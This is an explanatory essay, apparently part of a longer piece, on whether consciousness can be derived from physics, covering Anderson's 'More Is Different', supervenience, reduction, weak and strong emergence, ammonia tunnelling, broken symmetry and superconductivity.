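# Can Consciousness Be Derived from Particle Physics? Anderson's "More Is Different", Emergence and Reductionism

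## What does it mean to say that consciousness emerges from physics?

Emergence occurs when a whole made of many interacting parts has properties that the parts lack. A piece of gold is shiny, for example, though a single gold atom is not. Graphite is soft and black while diamond is hard and transparent, though both consist only of carbon atoms. In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by this novelty and counts the nature of consciousness among the philosophical questions that depend on it. No electron feels pain, and presumably no single neuron does either, but a person with a brain made of them does. Many scientists therefore say that consciousness emerges from the physics of the brain.

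People use "consciousness emerges from physics" to make very different claims. Some mean that consciousness is a consequence of the known laws of physics, as the hardness of diamond is. Others mean nearly the opposite, that no amount of physics would let anyone work out that brains are conscious. Writers on both sides cite the physicist P. W. Anderson's four-page paper *More Is Different* (1972).

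### Fixing and deriving

Three questions are tangled together in the claim that consciousness emerges from physics:

- Do the physical facts fix the facts about consciousness? Once every particle and field is in place, could anyone's experience still have been different?
- Could human beings, with the time and computers they have, derive the facts about consciousness from the physical facts?
- Could an ideal reasoner do it, one who knew all the physics and never ran short of time, memory or computing power?

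A tornado shows how the answers can differ. The motions of the air molecules fix where the tornado is. No forecaster can derive weeks in advance where it will touch down, because tiny differences in today's air grow into large ones later. But an ideal reasoner who knew the exact state of every molecule could, quantum chance aside.

The idea of an ideal reasoner comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician who imagined an intellect able to calculate the whole future from the present state of the world. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls it a "Laplacean superbeing" and points out that what it can deduce depends on the information it starts with. It might have only the laws and the initial conditions, or a complete record of every particle throughout space and time. With the complete record, it could work out which atoms had joined into molecules,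 even if the laws of chemistry did not follow from the laws of atoms.

Philosophers say that one set of facts *supervenes* on another when the second fixes the first, so that the first cannot differ unless the second does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must share the original's colours and shapes, since nobody can change those without moving pigment, but it can differ in price and authorship, which depend on history outside the canvas. If consciousness supervenes on the physical, then an exact physical duplicate of a person, in an exact duplicate of that person's surroundings, has the same experiences.

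Almost everyone accepts some version of supervenience, including many dualists, who think that the mind is not physical. Supervenience is the claim that two things cannot differ mentally without differing physically, and people disagree about how strong the word "cannot" is. In the strong form, the claim holds in every possible world, just as two perfect spheres with the same volume cannot differ in surface area. In the weaker form, it holds only as a law of nature. Metals that conduct electricity equally well at a given temperature also conduct heat about equally well, for example, but it is easy to imagine a world with other laws. The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated the difference with a creator who has made everything physical and either has finished or, if only the weaker form is true, still has to lay down further laws before consciousness appears. Even the strong form is only a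 claim that mental and physical facts vary together. It doesn't explain why they do or imply that anyone could derive one from the other.

### Reduction: the temperature of a gas

In 1961, the philosopher Ernest Nagel published a model of reduction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* treats as the start of the recent debate. In this model, a scientist reduces one theory to another by deriving the laws of the first from the laws of the second. If the two theories use different vocabularies, the derivation also needs *bridge principles*, which link their terms.

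The textbook case is heat. Take $N$ molecules, each of mass $m$, in a cubic box with sides of length $L$. A molecule that moves towards a wall at speed $v_x$ bounces back with its momentum reversed, a change of $2mv_x$, and returns to the same wall after a time $2L/v_x$. On average, then, it pushes on the wall with a force of $mv_x^2/L$. Add up all the molecules and divide by the area of the wall to get the pressure $P$. Since the molecules favour no direction, the average of $v_x^2$ is a third of the average of the full $v^2$, and in a volume $V = L^3$ this gives

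$$PV = \tfrac{2}{3}\,N\,\left\langle \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 \right\rangle .$$

This is pure mechanics, and temperature appears nowhere in it. But experiments on thin gases show that they obey $PV = NkT$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a constant of nature. The two equations agree if

$$\left\langle \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 \right\rangle = \tfrac{3}{2}\,kT ,$$

and that is the bridge principle: the temperature of the gas is, up to a constant, the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Anyone who has it can explain why the pressure rises in a sealed can on a fire. The molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often.

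For temperature, the answer to all three questions is yes. The motions of the molecules fix the temperature, and people have derived it from those motions, so an ideal reasoner certainly could. Explaining temperature this way doesn't make it any less real.

Temperature is also emergent in McKenzie's broad sense, because a single molecule does not have one. *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (Carroll and Parola, 2024) uses it as a standard example. So a property can be both emergent and reducible, though people often talk as if the two were opposites. Temperature amounts to mean kinetic energy in an ordinary gas, but this equation fails for matter so cold that quantum effects dominate the motion, and it does not apply to the temperature of light.

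### Weak emergence: a glider in the Game of Life

A property is *weakly emergent* when the whole has it, the parts lack it, and it follows in principle from the parts and their laws but is surprising or hard to derive. The definition requires surprise or difficulty because otherwise, as Chalmers remarks, filing cabinets and decks of cards would have many emergent properties.

The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, illustrates this with the Game of Life, a toy universe that the mathematician John Conway invented. It is an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every tick of a clock, each cell looks at its eight neighbours. A live cell stays live if two or three of them are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of them are live. That is the entire physics of this universe, and there is nothing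 in it about movement. Now start with these five live cells:

```
start    tick 1   tick 2   tick 3   tick 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

After four ticks the original shape is back, one cell further down and one cell to the right. Players of Conway's Game of Life call this pattern a glider, and it repeats this shift forever if nothing gets in its way. The cells themselves cannot move. The rules and the starting pattern fix everything the glider does, yet hardly anyone would predict it from reading the rules, and people discover it by running them.

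The example also shows what makes a higher-level description good. Carroll and Parola dislike definitions of emergence that rest on surprise, since what surprises one person may not surprise another, and they offer a test instead. Suppose somebody describes the grid only by where a glider is and the rule that it moves one diagonal step every four ticks. One can update all the cells for four ticks and then look for the glider, or find the glider first and then move it one step. If both routes always give the same result, the glider description is a genuine theory that emerges from the cell description. Its range is limited, and it fails when the glider runs into something.

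Bedau's own definition of weak emergence is stricter than "hard to derive". A property is weakly emergent if it follows from the facts about the parts *only by simulation*, which means working through every local step in turn. His best case is another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, which spreads rapidly, scatters debris and throws off gliders. Bedau holds that the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it, and it turns out to settle down after 1103 ticks. Even an ideal calculator would have to go through the same steps, though it would finish sooner. By this standard the lone glider is a marginal case, because anyone who has watched it for four ticks can predict that after four million it will be a million cells further along its diagonal.

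On either definition, the ideal reasoner could derive the emergent facts from physics. According to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), scientists almost always mean something of this kind by "emergence". Someone who says that consciousness emerges in this sense is making the strong claim that the facts about experience follow from physics, however long it takes to derive them.

### Strong emergence

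A property is *strongly emergent* when it arises from the parts of a system but even an ideal reasoner who knew every physical fact could not deduce it. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is the only clear case, and that chemistry, biology and economics are at most weakly emergent. He thinks the state of a person's brain determines what that person experiences, but through additional basic laws of nature that connect physical states with experiences and do not follow from the laws of physics. So he answers yes to the question about fixing, with the weaker "cannot", and no to both questions about deriving.

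Whether he is right depends on arguments about experience in particular, but there are already two difficulties. First, Carroll and Parola observe that it is hard to say precisely when something is impossible to derive, since it may be that nobody has derived it yet. Second, some writers, including Bedau, also require a strongly emergent property to have causal powers of its own that affect the parts. Chalmers's definition does not require this, so a property might be impossible to deduce from physics and still make no difference to where any particle goes.

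### Which consciousness?

The word "consciousness", like "emergence", has several meanings. A person can be conscious in the sense of being awake, or conscious of a noise in the sense of attending to it and being able to report it. A third sense, *phenomenal consciousness*, refers to experience. A creature has it if there is "something it is like" to be that creature, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel (not Ernest Nagel, who wrote on reduction) put it. Examples include how red looks, how mothballs smell and how pain feels.

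*Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) separates the "easy" problems of consciousness from the *hard problem*. The easy problems are to explain how a brain discriminates between stimuli, integrates information, reports its own states, focuses attention, controls behaviour and wakes from sleep. They are easy only by comparison, and Chalmers thought the details might take a century or two to work out. The hard problem is to explain why any of this processing comes with experience at all.

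The easy problems are easy because each concerns something a brain does. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim described reduction as defining the target by what it does, then finding the physical mechanism that does it. The Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind's *Emergence* (2013) gives the example of cohesiveness. Water boils at 100 °C, whereas hydrogen sulphide, a similar molecule, boils at about −60 °C, so water is far more cohesive. Once cohesiveness is defined as having parts that attract one another, physics can explain it completely. Water molecules are bent, with a negative side and a positive side, so they attract each other electrically much more strongly than hydrogen sulphide molecules do.

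Verbal report seems explainable in the same way. Once we know the mechanism by which a brain accesses information about its own states and turns it into speech, there is no further question of why that is reporting. Experience, however, does seem to raise a further question. Chalmers's example was Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that neurons firing in step, at 35 to 75 cycles a second, bind an object's colour and shape into one perception. Even if they were right about the binding, one could still ask why the bound perception feels like anything. Some philosophers reply that this question is an illusion created by how we think about pain and colour, and that experience too is a matter of what brains do. But anyone who says that consciousness emerges from physics has to make clear which problem the claim is meant to solve.

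### Anderson's two commitments

Philip Warren Anderson (1923–2020) was an American theorist of solids and liquids who worked at Bell Laboratories, Cambridge and Princeton. He shared the 1977 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on magnetism and on electrons in disordered materials. *More Is Different* grew out of a lecture he gave in 1967. *Philip Warren Anderson* (Chandra, Coleman and Yu 2025), a memoir by three physicists who worked with him as graduate students, describes the paper's influence on biology, economics and philosophy, and notes that, oddly, the paper never uses the word "emergence".

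Anderson's paper has nonetheless become a standard reference on both mind and matter. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review, summarizes emergence as "more is different" and then applies the idea to perception and thought. George Ellis, who wrote *How Can Physics Underlie the Mind*, seems to read Anderson as an opponent of reductionism. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) instead places him on the side of weak emergence.

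In "More Is Different", Anderson fully accepts reductionism and grants that the same fundamental laws control all matter, including "the workings of our minds and bodies". Yet he denies that the higher-level sciences are applications of the ones below them: "Psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry." He held that even if the laws that govern electrons also govern every thought, it does not follow that someone who knew those laws well enough could work upwards from them to the mind.

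## What did Anderson argue in "More Is Different"?

"More Is Different" began as a lecture on which scientists do fundamental work, which Anderson gave in 1967 at the University of California's La Jolla campus. He published an expanded version in *Science* in August 1972. He was replying to the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who had divided research into two kinds. *Intensive* research looks for the fundamental laws of nature, while *extensive* research uses those laws to explain phenomena. Weisskopf counted high-energy physics and much of nuclear physics as intensive, and solid-state physics and perhaps biology as extensive.

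Anderson had heard a leading materials scientist quote this passage at a meeting on "fundamental problems in condensed matter physics", the physics of solids and liquids. The speaker urged the audience to accept that there were few or no such problems, and seemed to think that only device engineering was left. Anderson wrote the essay to oppose the inference behind this attitude, that if everything obeys the same fundamental laws, only the people working on those laws are studying anything fundamental. By that reasoning, only some particle physicists, astrophysicists, logicians and mathematicians, and few others, would be doing fundamental work.

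Anderson was still arguing the point two decades later, when he complained in *Is Complexity Physics?* (Anderson, 1991) that two prominent physicists had written in *The New York Times* that other branches of physics merely apply laws known since the 1920s. He asked what ideas like broken symmetry are, if not fundamental. He told Matthews (2012), in *Questions and answers with Philip W. Anderson*, that he had thought of "More Is Different" as a purely personal "letting off of steam" until an eminent scientist said at dinner thirty years later that it had changed his life.

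### Reduction without construction

Anderson accepts the *reductionist hypothesis*, that everything, including living things and minds, obeys the same fundamental laws. He rejects the *constructionist hypothesis*, that someone could start from those laws and reconstruct the rest of the world. People tend to confuse the two.

He gives two reasons why construction fails, scale and complexity. A large collection of particles does not behave like a simple extrapolation of a few particles. Entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity, and in his view the research needed to understand them is as fundamental as any other. He arranges the sciences in a rough hierarchy to make the point:

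| Science X | Its elementary entities obey the laws of science Y |
|---|---|
| Solid-state or many-body physics | Elementary particle physics |
| Chemistry | Many-body physics |
| Molecular biology | Chemistry |
| Cell biology | Molecular biology |
| … | … |
| Psychology | Physiology |
| Social sciences | Psychology |

(Many-body physics is the study of large numbers of interacting particles.) Each row is a reductionist claim, but Anderson denies that science X is therefore "just applied Y". Every step up the table needs new laws and concepts, and finding them takes as much inspiration and creativity as the step before. The table jumps from cell biology to psychology, and physiology appears only as the science beneath psychology. It therefore has little detail on the levels between single cells and a thinking person, which matter most for consciousness.

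Anderson's "new laws" are generalisations about what large systems do while obeying electrodynamics and quantum theory, which he takes to govern all ordinary matter. They are therefore quite unlike the extra basic laws that Chalmers proposes for consciousness, which would not be part of a complete physics. Anderson also says he does not mean that different fundamental laws become important at different scales, which physicists already know, since astronomers need general relativity and atomic physicists need quantum mechanics.

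### The ammonia molecule

To show how new behaviour can arise under unchanged laws, Anderson recalls a puzzle from graduate school. Chemists describe the ammonia molecule, NH₃, as a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the apex and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The pyramid has an *electric dipole moment*, meaning that one end is negative and the other positive, because the nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens are positively charged. But Anderson's professor was proving at the time that nothing has an electric dipole moment. Although the proof was about atomic nuclei, it relied only on the symmetry of space and time, so it should have applied to molecules too.

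The theorem covers only *stationary* states, which do not change in time, and an ammonia pyramid does change. The nitrogen can pass through the triangle of hydrogens and turn the pyramid inside out, like an umbrella in the wind. To do so it must get past an energy barrier, which is 2,023 cm⁻¹ high according to *Perspective* (2013), a review of how molecular spectra can test whether the constants of nature drift. (Spectroscopists measure energy in inverse centimetres, and 1 cm⁻¹ corresponds to a frequency of about 30 GHz.) A classical particle with too little energy to climb the barrier would stay on one side, but a quantum particle can pass through it, which physicists call *tunnelling*.

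The simplest quantum model of ammonia tracks only which side the nitrogen is on. Richard Feynman used it in his lectures, and UCSD's *The Ammonia Molecule (Maser)* follows his treatment. Zwiebach (2013), in *Two State Systems*, warns that such models are idealisations, valid only when one can ignore the system's other motions. The model works well for ammonia at room temperature because the next pair of states is far above the first in energy.

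Call the two arrangements $|U\rangle$, with the nitrogen up, and $|D\rangle$, with the nitrogen down. The *Hamiltonian*, the mathematical object that gives the energies of a system and determines how it changes, is

$$H = E_0 I - A\sigma_x = \begin{pmatrix} E_0 & -A \\ -A & E_0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $I$ leaves a state alone and $\sigma_x$ swaps up and down. $E_0$ is the energy that the molecule would have if the nitrogen never moved across, and it is the same for both arrangements because they are mirror images. $A$ is a positive number that measures the strength of the tunnelling. Written out, the Hamiltonian acts like this:

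$$H|U\rangle = E_0|U\rangle - A|D\rangle, \qquad H|D\rangle = E_0|D\rangle - A|U\rangle .$$

A state is stationary if $H$ only multiplies it by a number, which is then its energy. Neither $|U\rangle$ nor $|D\rangle$ passes this test, because $H$ mixes each of them with the other. But adding the two equations gives a state that does pass, and subtracting them gives another:

$$|+\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|U\rangle + |D\rangle\big), \quad E_+ = E_0 - A; \qquad |-\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|U\rangle - |D\rangle\big), \quad E_- = E_0 + A .$$

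These are the symmetric and antisymmetric states. In both, the nitrogen is equally likely to be above or below the hydrogens. The dipole moment is $+\mu$ with the nitrogen up and $-\mu$ with it down, so the average in either stationary state is $\tfrac12\mu - \tfrac12\mu = 0$, as the professor's theorem requires.

The two energies differ by $2A$, about 0.8 cm⁻¹, so a molecule can absorb microwaves at a frequency of $2A/h$, or about 24 GHz, where $h$ is Planck's constant. *Consistent histories for tunneling molecules subject to collisional decoherence* (2012) gives the same figure for the observed line. This energy difference also determines how fast a pyramid turns over. If the molecule starts as $|U\rangle$, the probability of finding the nitrogen on the other side after a time $t$ is $\sin^2(2\pi At/h)$. This probability first reaches 1 at $t = h/4A$, or about 21 trillionths of a second,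 and the cycle repeats about 24 billion times a second. Anderson gives a rounded figure of $3 \times 10^{10}$ per second.

The dipole moment is zero regardless of the details of the model. Reflecting the molecule in the plane of the hydrogens reverses its dipole moment and leaves its energy unchanged. If a stationary state is the only one with its energy, the reflection must turn it into itself, so its dipole moment equals minus itself and must be zero. The argument would fail if $A$ were exactly zero, since $|U\rangle$ and $|D\rangle$ would then have the same energy and each would be stationary. Anderson rules this out on the principle that in quantum mechanics there is always a way to get from one state to another unless a symmetry forbids it, so in a finite molecule $A$ may be tiny but is not zero. He concludes that a stationary state must always have the same symmetry as the laws that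 govern it.

### From phosphine to sugar

After showing that ammonia obeys the theorem, Anderson asks whether heavier molecules also obey it in any useful sense. Phosphine, PH₃, has the same shape as ammonia and is twice as heavy. Anderson writes that it inverts at one-tenth of ammonia's frequency, but that figure is wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Spectroscopists had searched for phosphine's inversion for more than 80 years without finding it when Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016) calculated how large the effect should be in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*. For a molecule in its lowest state, they calculated a splitting of at most $10^{-10}$ cm⁻¹, at least eight billion times smaller than ammonia's. The splitting is so small because phosphine's barrier is about five and a half times as high as ammonia's and also wider, and the tunnelling rate falls roughly exponentially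 with both height and width.

The splitting should grow if the molecule is vibrating like an umbrella opening and closing. With three units of this vibration, the calculation gave about 300 kHz. *Search for Inversion Splitting of Phosphine* looked for the splitting in this state with spectral lines only 150 kHz wide and found nothing, so the calculated value may, if anything, be too large. *Symmetry classification of hyperfine rovibrational molecular phase space* (2026) still treats phosphine as a rigid pyramid and expects its inversion to be observable only with four or more units.

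Anderson's one-tenth would be roughly right for heavy ammonia, ND₃, in which deuterium replaces the hydrogen. *Environment induced localization and superselection rules in a gas of pyramidal molecules*, by Jona-Lasinio, Presilla and Toninelli, lists splittings for four pyramidal molecules, including a much lower estimate for phosphine. The last column below uses each splitting to give the time $h/4A$ that an undisturbed molecule would take to turn inside out.

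| Molecule | Splitting $2A$ (cm⁻¹) | Time to invert |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia, NH₃ | 0.81 | 21 trillionths of a second |
| Heavy ammonia, ND₃ | 0.053 | 0.3 billionths of a second |
| Phosphine, PH₃ (Sousa-Silva and colleagues) | at most $10^{-10}$ | at least 0.17 seconds |
| Phosphine, PH₃ (Jona-Lasinio and colleagues) | $3.3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 8 minutes |
| Arsine, AsH₃ | $2.7 \times 10^{-18}$ | 10 weeks |

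The correct figure makes inversion die out sooner than Anderson thought, which is consistent with his conclusion. But it also shows that size alone is not responsible. Ammonia and phosphine both have four atoms, yet ammonia inverts billions of times a second and nobody has ever observed phosphine inverting. The height and width of the barrier matter most in small molecules, and the number of parts becomes decisive only in much larger systems.

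His next example is phosphorus trifluoride, PF₃. He says that nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate, but that in theory a molecule prepared in one orientation would invert "in a reasonable time". This seems optimistic given the phosphine figures, because fluorine atoms are nineteen times as heavy as hydrogen atoms and heavier atoms tunnel more slowly.

Anderson's next example is sugar, whose molecules have about 40 atoms. They are *chiral*, which means that they exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All the sugar that living things make has the same handedness, and a molecule never switches to the other form, either by tunnelling or by thermal agitation at ordinary temperatures. Anderson says that at this point we must forget about inversion and ignore the mirror symmetry of the laws, which is "not repealed, but broken" in sugar. Chemists who make sugar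 from symmetrical ingredients get equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed molecules, and Anderson says that it took living matter to produce an unequal mix.

In 1927, Friedrich Hund pointed out that the lowest state of a chiral molecule should be an equal mixture of its left- and right-handed forms. Such a mixture would not rotate polarised light, but real chiral molecules do. This is partly because tunnelling between the two forms is so slow. McKenzie adds that when the splitting is this small, even a weak interaction with neighbouring molecules can destroy the quantum mixture and leave the molecule in one form. The same happens to ammonia in a warm, dense gas, which is why it usually has a definite shape.

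### Shapes that no state has

Anderson uses ammonia to show that symmetry is of great importance in physics, and to show what a scientist needs to understand a molecule. Ammonia's internal structure is a lopsided pyramid, but its stationary states are symmetrical, so none of them has that shape. Anderson challenges the reader to predict the inversion from the laws of quantum mechanics without ever using the pyramid.

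Computer calculations have since made some progress on this challenge. McKenzie describes calculations for small molecules that treat both electrons and nuclei as quantum particles. For D₃⁺, an ion of three deuterium nuclei, the most probable arrangement of the nuclei is the triangle that experimenters observe. In ammonia, the corresponding probability has two equal peaks, one for each pyramid. A chemist can therefore get the shape from the theory instead of assuming it, but must still recognise the peaks in the probability distribution as pyramids, so the concept of shape is still needed.

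Anderson's other example is the atomic nucleus. Physicists used to picture it as a featureless round ball, but around the early 1950s they realised that many nuclei behave as if they were shaped like a football or a plate, although no stationary state of a nucleus has a dipole moment. The evidence comes from the energies at which nuclei absorb and emit radiation. When a large football-shaped body rotates end over end, quantum mechanics allows it only certain rotational energies, in the proportions 6, 20, 42 and so on. A featureless round ball has no such series. When physicists find nearly this pattern in a nucleus, they conclude that it is football-shaped.

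But three, four or ten particles whirling around one another do not define a football. Anderson argues that such a shape can be rigorously defined only for a system of very many bodies, in the *$N \to \infty$ limit*, where $N$ is the number of parts. A real nucleus only approaches this behaviour. He says that someone with a computer and the fundamental laws would have to do "two impossible things" to derive the shape, first working out how infinitely many particles behave and then applying the result to a nucleus, which has finitely many.

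That argument concerns the concept of shape. It does not rule out calculating the energies of one particular nucleus directly, since a nucleus has a finite number of particles. But the result would be a list of energies, and a person would still need to know how footballs rotate to see why the energies form that pattern.

### Large numbers and broken symmetry

Anderson's most important inference is that the state of a very large system need not have the symmetry of the laws that govern it, and usually has less. He calls this *broken symmetry*. In some crystals every repeating unit has a dipole moment pointing the same way. The opposite arrangement has exactly the same energy, so the crystal ought to pass back and forth between the two, as an ammonia molecule does. It does not, because no thermal or quantum process could reverse so many units at once, even in a time comparable to the age of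 the universe.

Ordinary crystals break a different symmetry. The laws of physics are the same at every point in space, and a liquid is also the same throughout, on average. But a crystal has atoms at particular places and gaps between them. Because its pattern repeats only at fixed distances, it is less symmetrical than something perfectly uniform, even though people tend to think of crystals as very symmetrical and Anderson agrees that their regular pattern is beautiful.

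Ammonia shows how many molecules together can break a symmetry that each has on its own. When experimenters compressed ammonia gas, its 24 GHz spectral line shifted to lower frequencies and reached zero at about 1.7 atmospheres. For heavy ammonia, the line reached zero at about 0.1 atmospheres. Anderson had suggested in 1949 that the electric forces between the molecules might be responsible. Jona-Lasinio, Presilla and Toninelli (2002) turned this idea into a quantitative model in *Interaction induced localization in a gas of pyramidal molecules*.

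Suppose that in one molecule the nitrogen happens to be on one side. The molecule then has a dipole moment, which polarises its neighbours, and their electric field tends to hold the nitrogen where it is. Let $m$ be the average position of the nitrogens, with $+1$ for all up, $-1$ for all down and 0 for the symmetric state. Let $G$ be the strength of the interaction, which increases with pressure. If each molecule feels only the average effect of the others, the energy per molecule is

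$$E(m) = E_0 - A\sqrt{1-m^2} - \tfrac12 G m^2 .$$

The tunnelling term is lowest at $m = 0$ and the interaction term is lowest at $m = \pm 1$. When $G$ is smaller than $A$, the total is lowest at $m = 0$ and the gas is symmetrical. When $G$ is larger than $A$, the lowest energy occurs at

$$m = \pm\sqrt{1 - A^2/G^2} .$$

The formula for the energy is the same for up as for down, but the gas now has two lowest states, and each is lopsided. A quantity like $m$, which is zero when the symmetry is intact and nonzero when it is broken, is called an *order parameter*. Using only the measured properties of the molecules, Jona-Lasinio and colleagues calculated that the line should vanish at 1.695 atmospheres for ammonia and 0.111 for heavy ammonia, in close agreement with the experiments. The mechanism is less certain than this agreement suggests. *Consistent histories for tunneling molecules subject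 to collisional decoherence* favours collisions in general over electric forces between dipoles, citing ammonia's collisions with hydrogen and helium, which have no dipole moment.

In the model, the mostly-up and mostly-down states of a gas of $N$ molecules become perfectly distinct only in the limit of infinite $N$. Their *overlap*, a measure of how much the two quantum states coincide, is $(A/G)^N$. If $G$ is twice $A$, the overlap is about one in a thousand for ten molecules and about $10^{-30}$ for a hundred. In the infinite limit the overlap is exactly zero, and Jona-Lasinio and colleagues note that nothing that acts on a finite number of molecules can then turn one state into the other.

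Real gases and crystals are finite, but a visible piece of matter contains so many atoms that nobody could measure how it differs from an infinite one. Anderson holds that it is "not only convenient but essential" to treat such matter as undergoing mathematically sharp *phase transitions*. Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether the need for an infinite idealisation shows that the behaviour cannot be derived from the laws of finite systems.

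### Rigidity and superconductivity

A broken symmetry produces new behaviour, and Anderson's simplest example is the rigidity of solids. When you push one end of a ruler, the other end moves too. The atoms have settled into fixed positions relative to one another because that lowers their energy, so the ruler responds to the push as a single body, although no individual atom is rigid in this sense.

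The original symmetry also has a lasting effect on the crystal. Because the laws of physics are the same everywhere, sliding a whole crystal sideways takes no energy. Shifting each part slightly more than the part next to it therefore takes very little energy, as long as the shift changes gradually over a long distance. These disturbances travel through the crystal as sound waves.

Rigidity is so familiar that it hardly seems to need explaining. Anderson imagines an intelligent being made of gas, living on Jupiter or in a cloud of hydrogen near the centre of the galaxy. Such a being might find ordinary crystals more baffling than superfluid helium, which flows without friction.

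His most spectacular example is superconductivity, in which a cold metal carries electric current with no resistance. In quantum mechanics an electron's state has a *phase*, like the position of a wave within its cycle. Shifting the phase of every electron by the same amount changes nothing observable, which is an example of *gauge symmetry*. In a superconductor, electrons form pairs, and the pairs break this symmetry by locking into a common phase, much as the atoms of a crystal lock into position. The locked phase is also rigid, and that rigidity allows current to flow without resistance.

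Anderson remarks that physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they did so. Mermin (2012), in *More and Different*, a review of Anderson's collected essays, puts the delay at 32 years from the creation of quantum mechanics. It took that long even though experiments in Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory had already shown that superconductors existed. Mermin adds that nobody who looked only at the basic equations for matter and electromagnetism would have guessed that broken gauge symmetry was the key to superconductivity.

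Very able physicists failed for thirty years to explain superconductivity. This is good evidence against the constructionist hypothesis as a description of how science can work, but much weaker evidence that an ideal reasoner couldn't derive superconductivity from the basic laws. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer eventually explained it in terms of electrons obeying quantum mechanics, so physicists had lacked an idea about how to apply the laws, not an extra law.

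### From crystals to living things

Anderson acknowledges that his essay becomes more speculative as he moves up the hierarchy. He asks whether matter can break the symmetries of space and time more thoroughly than a crystal does. His first candidate is a structure regular enough to be read, but with parts that vary from place to place and so carry information, such as DNA, a line of type or a film. He calls this "information-bearing crystallinity" and thinks it is probably essential to life, though he is unsure whether life needs any further broken symmetry.

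Another candidate is regularity in time. Living things often use rhythms to extract energy from their surroundings, as an engine does with its repeated cycles, and to handle information, as people do in speech. Computers also work by regular pulses. Anderson also suggests that parts might acquire functions and then become specialised, so that at some point it makes more sense to talk about increasing complication than decreasing symmetry.

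Anderson then concedes that there may be "no useful parallel" between the way complexity appears in simple many-body physics and chemistry and the way it appears in truly complex biological and cultural systems. He expects only one thing to carry over, which is that the relationship between a system and its parts is "intellectually a one-way street". Building up from the parts will be all but impossible, but breaking the whole down into its parts may still be very fruitful. His examples are the reduction of genetics to biochemistry and Brian Josephson's prediction that a current can flow between two superconductors even when a thin barrier separates them. Anderson doubts that Josephson would have made this prediction without understanding the broken symmetry.

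Anderson therefore wants scientists at each level to pay attention to the others. He criticises the physicist Brian Pippard, whom he takes to recommend that each science cultivate its own valley instead of building roads over the mountains between them. Anderson thinks these roads are often the quickest way to another part of one's own science, but that nobody can see them from within one science alone.

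Anderson ends with two illustrations of his title that he jokingly says come from economics. The first is Karl Marx's claim that differences of quantity become differences of quality. The second is an exchange in which F. Scott Fitzgerald remarked that the rich are different from other people, and Ernest Hemingway replied that yes, they have more money.

### What the essay says about the mind

The word "consciousness" does not appear in "More Is Different". Anderson remarks that the fundamental laws control our minds and that psychology is not applied biology, but otherwise he discusses the mind mainly near the end, where he complains about molecular biologists who seem determined to reduce everything about human beings to "only" chemistry, "from the common cold and all mental disease to the religious instinct".

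He objects that these biologists skip too many steps. He thinks there are more levels of organisation between human behaviour and DNA than between DNA and quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact, and each level can need a whole new set of concepts. So discovering which molecules are out of balance in a mental illness would not explain the illness without also working out what those molecules do to cells, circuits and behaviour.

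All of this is about behaviour, illness and belief, which are mostly "easy" problems in Chalmers's sense. Anyone who quotes the essay as an explanation of consciousness is relying on an analogy between experience and superconductivity that Anderson does not draw in it. His doubts about a parallel with truly complex systems apply here too. He wrote directly about consciousness only later.

### Anderson's definition of emergence

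The essay does not use the word "emergence", but Anderson adopted it later. In the 1991 column he wrote that a large collection of simple objects can abandon its own symmetry, and that of the forces governing it, and so acquire the "emergent property" of a new symmetry. In the 2012 interview with Matthews he explained the title in the same terms, saying that a simpler substructure gives rise to something conceptually new ("different"), usually through a change of scale ("more").

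Anderson's most careful definition, which Mermin quotes from the collected essays, is that an emergent phenomenon is "obedient to the laws of the more primitive level" but "not conceptually consequent" on it. The first half restates the reductionist hypothesis, and the second half denies the constructionist one.

*Laws of complexity are emergent* (2011) reproduces an argument for the second half that Anderson gave for a 1995 colloquium on complexity. The same kind of broken symmetry that makes metals superconduct also occurs among helium-3 atoms, which become a superfluid within a few thousandths of a degree of absolute zero, and among the protons and neutrons in nuclei and neutron stars. Likewise, the rules of computation are the same whether a digital computer is built from relays, vacuum tubes, transistors or neurons. He concluded that those rules are logically independent of the physical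 laws of the material.

This conclusion goes too far if it means that the rules do not follow from the physics of any particular machine. The behaviour of a transistor circuit might follow from the physics of transistors, and that of a relay circuit from the physics of relays, even though both carry out the same computation. But the examples do show that one cannot find out why such different systems behave alike by studying the details of only one of them.

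The phrase "conceptually consequent" allows the same two readings. It could mean that people who knew only the lower-level laws would not think of the right concepts, as the history of superconductivity suggests. Or it could mean that the higher-level facts do not follow from those laws at all. Mermin comes close to the second reading when he describes the explanation of superconductivity as consistent with the quantum laws but not implied by them. Anderson's examples support the first reading much better, because physicists could account for each of them with quantum mechanics once they knew what to explain.

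## Is deriving the large from the small impossible in principle, or only in practice?

Anderson's examples support the claim that people cannot derive higher-level properties from lower-level laws unaided. The stronger claim, that even an ideal reasoner could not do so, matters much more for the mind. If an ideal reasoner could not derive the properties of a block of iron from its atoms, it would not be surprising if it could not derive those of a brain either.

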